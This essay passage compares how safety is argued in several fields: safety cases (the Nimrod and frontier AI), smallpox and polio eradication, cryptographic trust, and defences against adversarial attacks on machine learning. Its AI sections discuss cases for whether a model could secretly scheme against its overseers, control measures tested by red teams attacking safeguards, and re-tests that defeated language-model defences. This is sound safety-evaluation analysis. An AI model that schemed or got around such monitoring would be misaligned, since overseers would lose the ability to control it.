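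Peter Wilkinson, who had spent ten years regulating North Sea oil for the British government, answered in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepted the point about bias but said that British and Australian regulators challenge safety cases rigorously for that reason. He thought Leveson had relied too heavily on the Nimrod, a seriously flawed example, and had given no source for a claim that offshore oil had higher accident rates under safety cases. He added that rules have a similar weakness, because they amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe. Tracy White, an engineer on the mailing list, said that people used to rules call a system safe because they did x, y and z, but a safety case should also explain why x, y and z are enough.

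Both sides therefore agree that a safety case depends on a capable and sceptical reviewer, but they disagree about how often one will be available. The Nimrod supports Leveson, since its safety case did have a nominally independent reviewer, QinetiQ. Wilkinson could fairly reply that QinetiQ was an adviser to the project, not a regulator with the power to refuse approval. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, takes a view close to Leveson's, reporting that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

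There is little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Sujan and colleagues reviewed their use in six British industries and found that companies and regulators had adopted them because it seemed sensible to make safety reasoning explicit. They had no evidence that this works better than other kinds of regulation. One review of Britain's rules for major chemical hazards found no direct evidence that they had reduced the risk of accidents. Major accidents are too rare for easy comparison, and other things change at the same time. Rail safety in Britain, for instance, improved after safety cases were introduced in 1994, but it had already been improving, and the government was privatising the railways in the same years.

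Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases and work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. Yet in *Safety Cases* (2020), they call the evidence for its value poor and the worry about confirmation bias credible, and warn of a "crisis of legitimacy". They also note that many practitioners think well of safety cases. Some of the companies in a study that Wilkinson quotes had never examined their operations so systematically before. The evidence for safety cases is therefore mostly indirect. Experienced engineers find them useful, but nobody has measured how much, if at all, they reduce accidents.

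### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have nevertheless taken up the idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on them in 2024. Many of the published examples are sketches of how an argument might go.

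A common type of AI safety case is an argument that a model cannot do serious harm. To support such a claim about cyberattacks, testers can give the model hacking tasks and record how many it completes. The scores are direct evidence about those tasks, but experts must judge whether the tasks cover what a real attacker would try, whether the testers drew out the model's full ability, and how low a score must be to support the claim. In one published template, Feakins and colleagues found the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" linked directly to the evidence, with no argument connecting them. This leaves the expert judgement unstated, so reviewers cannot easily challenge it.

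Google DeepMind's scheming inability case concerns a harder question, whether a model could secretly work against the people who oversee it. Its evidence comes from tests, which can show that a model does badly at stealth (the ability to get around oversight) and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). The premise that a model without these abilities could not scheme successfully comes from theory, so accepting it is a matter of judgement, as is assuming that the model did its best in the tests.

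In another type, the control case, developers argue that monitoring and restrictions would stop a model from causing harm even if it tried. They can test this by having a team make a model attack the safeguards and counting how often the attacks succeed. They still have to judge whether the team's attacks were as good as the model's own would be, and whether the safeguards will work as well in real use.

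Serious outside challenge has the clearest example in AI of any of Haddon-Cave's safeguards. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about four person-months on DeepMind's argument. They first read it separately and listed their concerns. Later they checked its logic, looked for contrary evidence, questioned the theory behind it and developed three counter-cases, each a structured argument against it. QinetiQ failed to do this sort of work for the Nimrod. Such a review also addresses Leveson's complaint directly, because someone has the job of arguing the other side. However, an outside review team cannot withhold permission to release a model the way a nuclear regulator can for a power plant.

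An influential paper on AI safety cases also proposed that reviewers read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. They are right about the history, but it doesn't show that a second, opposing document would be useless. The DeepMind reviewers' counter-cases served much the same purpose as a risk case.

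Haddon-Cave wanted the safety case written in-house by the services, whose own people would be on board, instead of by the manufacturer. When an AI company writes its safety case in-house, the manufacturer is writing it. The company knows the system well but, like BAE, it wants its product approved.

AI safety cases also concentrate on the decision to release a model, whereas Haddon-Cave wanted a document that people would keep using and correcting for as long as the aircraft flew. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes did not crash. They want developers to record, from the start, how concern about a hazard changed the way they trained a model. AI developers have less of this evidence, since they train a model's behaviour instead of designing it part by part, but they could still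 document their choices of data and training methods. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a research agenda for implying that arguments from a company's organisation and culture matter only for weaker systems. They think such arguments matter more as systems become more capable. The Nimrod's history supports this view, because most of the faults Haddon-Cave found were in the organisations responsible for the aircraft.

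## Smallpox and polio: declaring a disease gone

In 1967, while smallpox was still spreading in Africa, Asia and South America, World Health Organization (WHO) experts settled what evidence they would need before calling it gone. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case, by contrast, already believed that the aircraft was safe. On 8 May 1980, delegates from all 155 WHO member states accepted that smallpox was gone, and nobody has caught it naturally since.

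A mistake would have been hard to undo, because the declaration was meant to let countries stop vaccinating. If the virus had survived somewhere, fewer people would have been immune to it each year.

### How WHO certified the end of smallpox

According to *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign, the director-general suggested in 1962 that a country could consider smallpox eradicated if it had no cases for three years after a satisfactory vaccination programme. The 1967 group instead used the end of transmission as its criterion. An expert committee restated this rule in 1971, requiring that at least two years pass after the last known case while health workers actively searched for others.

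The group had chosen the two-year figure arbitrarily and without much discussion, but it turned out to be cautious. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, outbreaks came to light 10 to 34 weeks after officials thought transmission had ended, well short of the required 104 weeks. After the campaign succeeded in the Indian subcontinent, WHO's smallpox staff believed one year would be enough where searching had been intensive, but they kept the two-year rule.

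The biology of smallpox made two years without a detected case strong evidence that the disease was gone. The virus had no animal hosts and did not lie dormant in people who had recovered, and the rare infections without symptoms did not spread. Any surviving chain of infection therefore had to keep producing visibly sick people. In a remote area the virus would soon run out of people to infect, and in a town it would cause too many cases to miss. Rajan worried that financial markets would look calm whether or not they held hidden risk, but hidden smallpox would soon have produced visible cases, provided that somebody was looking for them.

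National health workers searched for unreported cases, checked people for pockmarks, followed up rumours and sent specimens to laboratories. Each government then wrote a detailed report, and an international commission of outside scientists and health officials came to check it. They could visit anywhere they thought necessary, and they assessed whether the surveillance system would have found a case if one had occurred. WHO wanted the commissioners to be independent of both the government and WHO itself, which people might suspect of having a stake in the result. A Global Commission reviewed all the findings and signed the certificate of eradication on 9 December 1979.

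A new case from an unknown source would have restarted the two-year wait for certification. Weak surveillance would also have delayed certification, because WHO evaluated each country's system before setting a date for the commission's visit. The discovery of an animal host would probably have ended the project, as it had for yellow fever. The Rockefeller Foundation's health commission chose yellow fever for global eradication in 1915, but the aim became untenable in the 1930s when researchers realised that animals carried the virus.

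A laboratory infection tested the rule ten months after the last natural case, in Somalia in October 1977. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox from a laboratory on the floor below and died in September 1978, according to the history site Origins. The 1971 definition already excluded "well-defined and contained importations", and the Global Commission treated the laboratory escape in the same way. This stretched the wording, but the source was known and the outbreak was over. The commission was certifying that smallpox no longer spread naturally, not that every laboratory had destroyed its stocks, which nobody could have verified.

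The commission's information was also incomplete. In the mid-1960s, variolation, an old method of immunising people by infecting them with smallpox material, caused outbreaks in China that WHO did not hear about until 1984. The omission did no harm because those outbreaks had ended long before 1979.

### How a polio vaccine can cause polio

Polio is much harder to find. Most infected people never know that they have it, and the virus has three types that differ in how often they paralyse. Type 1 paralyses about one infected person in 200, and type 2 about one in 2,000. If each type 2 infection carries that risk independently, the chance that an outbreak of n infections paralyses nobody is

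(1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

A polio outbreak that infects 1,000 people has about a 61 percent chance of paralysing none of them. It would have to infect about 6,000 people before the chance of at least one paralysed patient reached 95 percent. Testing sewage for the virus helps, but many of the countries at highest risk had few testing sites or insensitive ones.

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO, UNICEF and Rotary International, has relied mainly on an oral vaccine since 1988. The vaccine contains live but weakened virus, which multiplies in a child's gut and can spread to other people and immunise some of them. Cases of paralysis have fallen by more than 99.9 percent. Doctors last detected wild type 2 virus in 1999, and a certification commission declared it eradicated in September 2015.

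The weakened virus can mutate, however, and regain its power to paralyse. Sometimes this happens within a few weeks in a single vaccinated child. In a community where many people lack immunity, the vaccine virus can pass from person to person for months, until it spreads and paralyses as the wild virus does. Epidemiologists call such a strain a circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus. Between 2006 and May 2016 they detected 721 cases of paralysis from these strains, more than 94 percent of them caused by type 2, according to *Cessation of Trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine and Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2016). Because wild type 2 virus was gone, the vaccine was the only remaining source of type 2 polio.

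GPEI therefore planned a worldwide switch from the trivalent vaccine, which covered all three types, to a bivalent vaccine that left out type 2. Routine vaccination would then stop introducing new type 2 virus into the population. Experts expected virus already circulating to cause about three outbreaks in the first year and fewer each year after that. Most children would still be immune at first, so health workers would have two or three years to stop these outbreaks.

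One weakness of the plan was that its main tool for stopping an outbreak was another live type 2 vaccine. A campaign could end transmission if it immunised enough children, but if it missed too many, it could start a new outbreak that would need still more vaccine. The injected vaccine, made from killed virus, carried no such risk. It protects children well against paralysis but is less effective at keeping the virus from spreading through the gut. In Egypt, which had very high coverage with the injected vaccine, vaccine-derived virus circulated for about two years between 2020 and 2022 with no recorded cases of paralysis in children.

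### The conditions for the switch

GPEI's strategic plan for 2013 to 2018 listed a trigger and prerequisites for the switch, and WHO's advisers later restated some of these as readiness criteria. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) compared the conditions with what happened. The main conditions were these.

| Condition | Finding in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Wild type 2 virus certified as eradicated | Met |
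| Bivalent vaccine licensed and in good supply | Met |
| All countries switch at the same time | Met, with very few short delays |
| No persistent vaccine-derived type 2 virus | Not met: Nigeria reported vaccine-derived virus in Borno on 28 April 2016, during the switch |
| At least one dose of injected vaccine in every country's schedule | Not met: about half the necessary supply was available, and 20 countries had not started |
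| Stockpile of type 2 vaccine for outbreaks | Not met: 750 million doses planned, 519 million secured |
| Capacity to respond to outbreaks | Not met: too little vaccine to follow the response protocol |
| Surveillance able to find type 2 virus | Not met: seven vaccine-derived viruses were circulating undetected |
| Routine vaccination coverage rising 10 percent a year in the highest-risk countries | Not met |
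| Leftover trivalent vaccine destroyed within three months | Not met in several countries |

Soon after the switch, other evaluators had reported that the programme had largely met the prerequisites and readiness criteria. They could not have known about some of the failures, such as the undetected viruses. Judging by its number of mutations, one strain in the Philippines had been spreading since about March 2014, but nobody found it until June 2019. By contrast, the hidden smallpox outbreaks in Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria had all been found within 34 weeks of the supposed end of transmission. But officials did know by 2015 that there would not be enough injected vaccine, and they had deliberately settled for a smaller stockpile.

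Some of the conditions were also too vague for anyone to show they hadn't been met, because the plan called for high immunity and adequate surveillance without always giving a number. Molodecky and Sutter proposed a standard where the plan set none and asked a panel of senior polio experts to endorse it, so a few of the "not met" findings rest on standards written after everyone knew the outcome.

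### Unanimous advice to go ahead

The decision rested largely on the advice of WHO's Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE) and its polio working group. The original condition for the switch was that all persistent vaccine-derived type 2 virus had been absent for at least six months. A strain counted as persistent if it circulated for more than six months after its detection. In April 2015 SAGE told countries to plan firmly for a switch in April 2016. It would consider a delay only if the working group judged the risk of persistent transmission high.

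This reversed the burden of proof, much as NASA's Marshall centre had done with Thiokol on the night before the Challenger launch. The first rule required six months of evidence that the virus was absent, while the second allowed the switch to go ahead unless experts saw a high risk. When the working group met in September 2015, a persistent strain had last been detected less than four months earlier, in Nigeria in May. As Molodecky and Sutter describe the first rule, a persistent strain detected between March and September 2015 should have postponed the switch until at least April 2017.

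In WHO's *Report of the SAGE Polio Working Group Meeting* (2015), the group concluded that all persistent transmission had "probably been stopped", rated the remaining risk as low and unanimously recommended going ahead. The Nigerian strain did not reappear before the switch, and Molodecky and Sutter accept that this condition was largely met apart from the late discovery in Borno. But the group had based its recommendation on a forecast instead of an observation.

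Its other main reason was that GPEI had shown it could stop outbreaks quickly, ending 11 of 12 within six months between 2010 and 2015. That count left out Nigeria and Pakistan, which had about 60 percent of the type 2 vaccine-derived cases recorded between 2010 and the switch. The 12 outbreaks had also occurred while children everywhere still routinely received type 2 vaccine. After the switch, health workers would be fighting outbreaks in populations that were losing their immunity to type 2, so the record was a poor guide to how quickly they could stop them.

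The working group thought the risks of delay significantly outweighed those of proceeding. It estimated that the type 2 component was paralysing 100 to 200 people a year directly, in addition to the outbreaks. The risk of an outbreak near the switch would exist whatever date countries chose, and stopping the vaccine was the only lasting remedy. According to a table that WHO (2015) published with the report, countries might also take a postponed date less seriously and prepare less for it.

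On 20 October, SAGE confirmed the dates, as reported in GPEI's *SAGE confirms global polio vaccine switch date as April 2016* (2015). According to the Pan American Health Organization's *Regional Polio Meeting* (2015), the record of an earlier meeting in Colombia, the decision would be "irrevocable" once SAGE confirmed the dates.

According to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* (2025), several modelling groups found widening gaps in type 2 immunity, and GPEI responded with extra vaccination campaigns in parts of Africa. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, however, two rounds took place back to back in March and April 2016, after nearly a year without one. They left immunity inadequate and introduced fresh vaccine virus just before the switch. Molodecky and Sutter blame the outbreaks that surfaced about a year later on a rush to fulfil the requirements.

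### Success, then a tenfold rise in cases

The switch itself went well. Over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the vaccine. GPEI's 2016 announcement *One Step Close to Eradication* quotes WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, calling the switch a "marvellous feat".

Blake, Pons-Salort and colleagues analysed stool and sewage samples collected up to August 2017 and found that type 2 vaccine virus had disappeared rapidly from most places (*Type 2 poliovirus detection after global withdrawal of trivalent oral vaccine*). Roland Sutter, who was responsible for the policy at WHO and co-wrote the study, announced the result on GPEI's website (*Study shows "the switch" was a success*). He wrote that the switch had "achieved its desired goal", but that outbreaks in the Horn of Africa, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were proving very difficult to end.

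The measurements were sound, but they could not show whether the plan had worked. Vaccine virus was bound to become rarer once most countries stopped giving the vaccine, and most children were still immune in the first 15 months. The plan's success depended on what happened later, when immunity had fallen. Molodecky and Sutter (2025), in *Global withdrawal of Sabin oral poliovirus type 2 vaccine in 2016*, wrote that GPEI's difficulty in ending outbreaks had become apparent within 12 to 18 months of the switch. The announcement therefore relied on data from the period when this difficulty was beginning to show.

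In the third year after the switch, 84 people in seven countries had type 2 vaccine-derived polio. There were 544 cases in 21 countries in the fourth year and more than 1,000 cases in the fifth. GPEI used about 110 million doses of outbreak vaccine in each of the third and fourth years. Its use didn't rise with cases because the stockpile was running low and manufacturers had stopped making the bulk vaccine. *Evolving epidemiology of poliovirus serotype 2 following withdrawal of the serotype* (Macklin, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2020) traced outbreaks to the campaigns meant to stop such outbreaks.

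Many governments then delayed their campaigns to wait for a new oral vaccine with a more stable virus. The vaccine arrived in 2021, and by May 2024 it had itself started at least 15 outbreaks. *Global Impact of Mass Vaccination Campaigns on Circulating Type 2 Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus* (2025) compared campaigns with the two vaccines in 13 countries and found no significant difference in most of them, though the new vaccine did worse in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

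From January 2010 to April 2016, vaccine-derived type 2 virus caused 318 cases in 15 countries. Between then and the 2024 evaluation, it infected people in 53 countries and paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 of them. The evaluation calls this a tenfold increase, but the second period is longer, and the annual rate rose about eightfold. The evaluation's tables list about 100 separate emergences, each a new strain descended from vaccine virus. By the time of the evaluation, GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion on outbreak response.

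A fair comparison also counts the direct vaccine injuries that the switch prevented. At the working group's rate of 100 to 200 a year, these would have totaled 800 to 1,600 over eight years. Adding outbreaks at their old rate gives perhaps 1,200 to 2,000 cases without the switch, compared with more than 3,300 with it. The outbreaks might also have grown without the switch, because GPEI was cutting back its preventive campaigns. Even so, the switch very probably increased type 2 polio, which it was meant to eliminate.

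### From "unqualified failure" to "failure"

The draft of *Evaluation of the Switch from trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine (tOPV) to bivalent* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) that GPEI opened to public comment in April 2024 called the switch "an unqualified failure". The final text, dated 30 September, says "the switch was a failure". Molodecky and Sutter also cut a remark that the emperor had no clothes, and changed the leaders' "inability or unwillingness" to see the problem to "inability". They did not change the figures for countries, children and money, so the finding is no weaker.

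The evaluators concluded that the overriding cause was that the programme failed to stop outbreaks and its leaders failed to recognise how serious the situation had become. On this view, the decision to withdraw the vaccine was sound but the response to the outbreaks was poor. Early events give this some support. The number of outbreaks that began with vaccine given before the switch was close to the forecast, and Pakistan and Syria quickly ended theirs with large campaigns. Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not end theirs quickly, and the virus spread to neighbouring countries.

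This diagnosis is flawed because the ability to stop outbreaks was itself a condition for the switch. If the programme lacked the vaccine and response capacity that the plan required, the decision to switch was premature. Molodecky and Sutter partly concede this when they attribute several contributing factors to "lapses in switch readiness".

In an interview for *Science* (Roberts, in *‘Unqualified failure’ in polio vaccine policy left thousands of kids paralyzed*), Kimberly Thompson, who heads a non-profit that models polio policy, instead blamed "obvious management and leadership errors". *Oral Polio Vaccine Is Unsafe for the World and Should Be Replaced* (John, Dharmapalan and colleagues, 2025) faults the long reliance on the oral vaccine and proposes that countries use the injected one. This would remove the source of new outbreaks, but the injected vaccine has to reach children through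 routine services, and coverage in several of the worst-affected countries remains low.

The evaluators' past work also affects how much weight their verdict deserves. GPEI described them as an external team, but Sutter had been responsible for the switch policy, and Molodecky had estimated population immunity for the programme beforehand. Peter Figueroa, a member of their advisory panel, had chaired the SAGE working group in 2014 and 2015. They disclosed all this. Sutter's judgement that the switch failed is more credible because it counts against his own work, but the evaluators' view that the policy was less at fault than the response calls for more caution. WHO had kept its own staff off the smallpox commissions to avoid this problem.

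### Criteria fixed in advance

Both programmes wrote down their conditions beforehand, a common safeguard against deciding too early, because people find it easier to specify good evidence before they are committed to a date or a result. For smallpox, the central condition was observable, and outsiders decided whether a country had met it. WHO also kept to its two-year requirement even though its own specialists thought one year would be enough. The polio conditions were looser, and the experts who judged whether they were met had helped to plan the switch. With 155 countries preparing for the same fortnight, the programme treated each unmet condition as a risk to manage rather than a reason to stop.

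The polio plan also had no definition of failure, no alternative plan and no scheduled review, so new leaders had no guidance on when to change course. Going back would have been difficult anyway. Manufacturers had stopped producing the type 2 component, and by 2019 GPEI's partners were asking for some production to restart, according to *Looking back at prospective modeling of outbreak response strategies for managing global* (Thompson, Kalkowska and Badizadegan, 2023). In remarks summarised by The Communication Initiative, Nicholas Grassly, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, said that bringing back the trivalent vaccine would be "an enormous blow" to the programme. Anyone who sets conditions for a step that is hard to reverse, such as lifting a ban on superintelligence, would need to decide in advance who can declare the conditions unmet and what happens then.

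GPEI still intends to withdraw the remaining oral vaccine one day. Since 2022 its strategy has aimed to eliminate vaccine-derived type 2 virus as well as wild type 1, according to GPEI's *Sustaining a Polio-free World* (2026). For the next withdrawal, Molodecky and Sutter recommend defining success and failure beforehand, reviewing progress every three months and reaching a final judgement after two years. They also want the plan's critics to write an alternative. They suggest that GPEI consider withdrawing the vaccine region by region, starting with Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific, where the risk is lowest. This would limit the damage from an early mistake, but success in those regions would be weak evidence that withdrawal would be safe in Nigeria or the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

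## Codes and machine-learning defences: trust based on failed attacks

WHO could certify the end of smallpox because its searchers would have found the disease if it had survived. Cryptographers, who design codes to keep data secret and confirm who sent it, similarly trust a cipher mainly because capable people have tried to break it and failed. But surviving smallpox would have made people visibly ill, whereas a flaw in a cipher stays hidden until somebody works it out, and that person may have good reasons not to publish it.

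### Why cryptographers rarely have a full proof

To prove a cipher secure outright, a mathematician would have to show that every possible method of breaking it, including methods nobody has thought of, is too slow to be practical. This is possible for a few systems. A one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length that is never reused, reveals nothing about the message's content however much computing power an attacker has. But the users must first share a secret key as long as everything they want to say. For the public-key codes that protect internet traffic, a general proof would also settle P versus NP, the best-known open question in complexity theory.

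Cryptographers therefore prove conditional statements, typically that anyone who could break a given scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that specialists believe is hard. Such proofs are useful because many schemes can depend on one well-studied problem. Trusting a scheme then requires trusting that the problem is hard, and the evidence for that is again that people have tried to solve it quickly and failed.

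The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a public trial of this kind since December 2016 to find codes that can withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the public-key codes now in use. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) says that each team had to publish its full design, list the known attacks and estimate how much computation each would take. NIST encouraged proofs from clearly stated assumptions but did not require them. Anyone could then attack the candidates, and after each round NIST decided which to keep.

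ML-KEM, the first method NIST chose for agreeing on secret keys, depends on the "presumed hardness" of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Although NIST was confident in ML-KEM, in March 2025 it chose a second method, HQC, based on different mathematics, so that it would still have a usable standard if a breakthrough defeated ML-KEM.

Classic McEliece, one of the candidates NIST did not choose, has a core that dates from 1978 and one of the longest records in the field. Cryptographers have improved the best attack on it several times, but the total gain is modest, and most of it came more than 30 years ago. This is stronger evidence than a record with no progress at all, because the improvements show that competent people worked on the problem. But Alagic and colleagues wrote that recent progress on related problems somewhat weakened the argument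 from its long history. NIST remained confident in its security and turned it down mainly because its very large keys made wide use unlikely.

### The Needham-Schroeder protocol: a proof that assumed honest users

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages, meant to let two people on a network confirm each other's identity. Suppose Alice wants to talk to Bob. Each sends the other a new random number, encrypted so that only the intended recipient can read it, and each shows who they are by returning the number they received. They then share two secret numbers that they can include in later messages as proof of identity.

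In 1989 Needham, Michael Burrows and Martín Abadi published a formal logic for analysing such protocols, and used it to conclude that this one was correct. Its rules set out what each participant is entitled to believe. Roughly, if Bob believes that only he and Alice know a secret, he may conclude that a message containing it comes from Alice. They assumed that participants were honest, so their analysis covered outsiders who intercepted or altered messages but not users who joined the protocol in order to cheat.

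Gavin Lowe, a computer scientist at Oxford, dropped this assumption in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995). His intruder is an ordinary user of the network, and other people willingly start conversations with him. If Alice does so, the intruder can convince Bob that he is Alice and learn both secret numbers. If Bob is a bank, the intruder can then ask it to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his own. Lowe fixed the flaw by adding a name to one of the messages.

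The flaw had gone unnoticed for 17 years, although the part of the protocol that contained it was only three messages long. People had examined the protocol in that time, and in 1981 Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco pointed out a different weakness, concerning out-of-date keys. Rechecking the steps of the 1989 proof would not have helped, because the logic was sound for honest users. The error was to rely on it for real networks, where some users are dishonest. It may also have mattered that Needham helped create both the protocol and the logic, because he probably had the same kind of attacker in mind both times.

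Lowe at first only conjectured that the corrected protocol was safe. In a later paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, he used a program that explores the possible sequences of events in a small system. The program found the flaw in the original protocol and none in the corrected one. He then proved that if the small system was secure, so was a system of any size.

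That proof still assumed that encryption was unbreakable. In *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) criticised earlier proofs of the corrected protocol for resting on "unfounded abstractions from cryptography", and gave a proof that applies to real encryption methods. Even this proof holds only if the encryption is secure, which again depends on problems that specialists believe are hard.

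### SIKE: ten years, then one hour

SIKE was another candidate in NIST's competition. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding a secret map, called an isogeny, between two elliptic curves. David Jao and Luca De Feo introduced the underlying scheme in 2011. In July 2022, NIST's *Third Round Status Report* advanced SIKE to the fourth round.

At the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, posted a way to recover SIKE's secret keys. Their paper, quoted in The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*, reports that breaking the smallest version took about 62 minutes on a single processor core. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gives about 20 hours for the largest version. A reduced version, for which Microsoft had offered a $50,000 prize, took less than five minutes. SIKE's designers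 accepted that it was insecure and advised people to stop using it.

A year earlier Costello, a member of the design team, had set out the case for trusting it in *The Case for SIKE*. He admitted to a "strong partisan bias" but gave serious reasons. Other famous problems in cryptography had lost some of their security within ten years of their introduction. In 1979, for example, Leonard Adleman published a faster way to solve the problem behind Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's 1976 system, and it would have broken the key sizes they first proposed. SIKE's problem had lost no security in its first decade. New analyses had shown that attacks would be harder than its inventors had thought, so the team had made SIKE's keys smaller.

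Costello also reported a "unanimous consensus among isogenists" on which known attack was the best. By a simple formula, that attack needed at least 2¹¹⁷ steps against the smallest version of SIKE, even if the attacker had more memory than all the computers in the world. The attack that broke SIKE took about an hour on one core, or roughly 2⁴³ clock cycles, so the formula overestimated SIKE's real security by a factor of at least about 10²². The specialists were right about the best attack then known, and the formula was accurate for that attack, but SIKE's security depended on the best attack that anyone could find.

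The value of a decade without a break can be put as a small calculation. Let d be the chance that the people who tried would have found a serious flaw if there was one. A clean record is certain if there is no flaw and has probability 1 − d if there is one, so

odds of a flaw after the record = odds before × (1 − d)

Someone who began with even odds and thought d was 90 percent should end with a 9 percent probability of a flaw. With d at 20 percent, the probability falls only to 44 percent. The number of years affects the result only through d.

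For SIKE, d was probably much lower than "ten years" suggests. Costello guessed that orders of magnitude more people could sketch the general idea of a leading lattice problem than could sketch SIKE's, and he saw this as a serious obstacle to SIKE's adoption. Much of the work he cited had refined estimates of the computing resources the known attack needed, and such work could not reveal a new attack. The older problems may have lost security in their first decade partly because more people were attacking them.

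But some specialists had already studied the extra information in the public keys, which the 2022 break exploited. Christophe Petit and others had found attacks that used it, though these worked only on variants of the scheme. Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny had tried several approaches, including that one, against the scheme itself and failed. Costello took their paper as evidence that "smart people have been working to try and break" the problem. He also thought that if such attacks became relevant, the designers could change the protocol to block them. The 2022 break combined the extra information with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 and that nobody had applied to SIKE. According to Alagic and colleagues, later attempts to repair the scheme were ineffective or had weaknesses in some cases.

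NIST had been less confident than SIKE's supporters. Lily Chen, a manager in its cryptography group, told FedScoop that SIKE had seemed promising but needed more study before NIST could adopt it. Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody* quotes Dustin Moody, who led the competition, as saying that the break was how NIST expected the process to work. He added that after three rounds "we were starting to gain some confidence in it". NIST was still inviting attacks and had not made SIKE a standard, so it had not closed the question prematurely. But if nobody had broken SIKE, NIST's confidence would presumably have kept rising, even though the scheme had always been just as weak.

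### Defences for image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers adopted a similar form of trial for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. In 2013 researchers reported adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people see no difference but the classifier gives the wrong label. Many groups then proposed defences, tested them against attacks and published the results.

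Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from papers accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The nine were all the accepted defences that were claimed to work even against an attacker with full knowledge of the system, except for two with mathematical guarantees. The researchers defeated six of the nine completely and one partly, under the conditions stated in each paper. The table compares accuracy on altered images for four of the defences. Its rows are not comparable with one another because the defences were tested on different sets of images.

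| Defence | Accuracy in the authors' test | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding pixel values, plus training on altered images | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the image before classifying it | over 60% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 33% | 0% |

All seven defences failed for the same reason. The standard tests rely on the gradient, a measure of how the classifier's output responds to small changes in the image. The defences hid or scrambled the gradient, so the tests found few of the errors that the classifier was still making. Some authors had considered a stronger test and dismissed it. One team called such a test "computationally impossible", and Athalye and colleagues then carried out an attack of that kind.

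The papers' own results sometimes contained a warning. An attack that used less information about the system did more damage to the defence based on recoding pixels than an attack with full information, which should not happen if both attacks are working properly. In the re-test, an older method, training on altered images, was also less effective when combined with this defence than it was alone. That older method was one of the two defences whose claims survived. The claims for both were more modest, and their accuracy in the re-test was about 47 and 15 percent.

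Reviewers and authors partly learned this lesson. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warned that attacks often fail only because of a correctable error in how people apply them, and that testing with attacks designed for older defences is "of very limited utility". The share of papers that tested a defence with attacks designed specifically to break it rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020.

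*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 newer defences, all accepted at leading conferences, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. Almost all the original papers had included attacks tailored to the defence, but some developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it. The successful attacks were simpler than the developers' own and needed no new techniques, so the developers already had the tools they needed.

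The re-testers chose these 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often published defences fail. However, they chose them before knowing the results and reported on all of them. They also contacted every team, and all but one replied and accepted that the attacks worked. Across the two studies, re-testing overturned at least part of the claims of 20 out of 22 defences. In terms of the calculation above, d was low for the teams' own tests, so a reader should have given little weight to a defence passing them.

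The 2018 study listed five warning signs that a defence was merely hiding the gradient, and Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. They argued that the list could not serve as a conclusive test. The absence of a sign may mean little even if its presence reliably indicates a fault, especially once authors design their papers around that sign.

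The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences and defeated most of them in over 90 percent of attempts. The original papers had reported failure rates near zero for most of the 12.

### When "nobody has broken it" is informative

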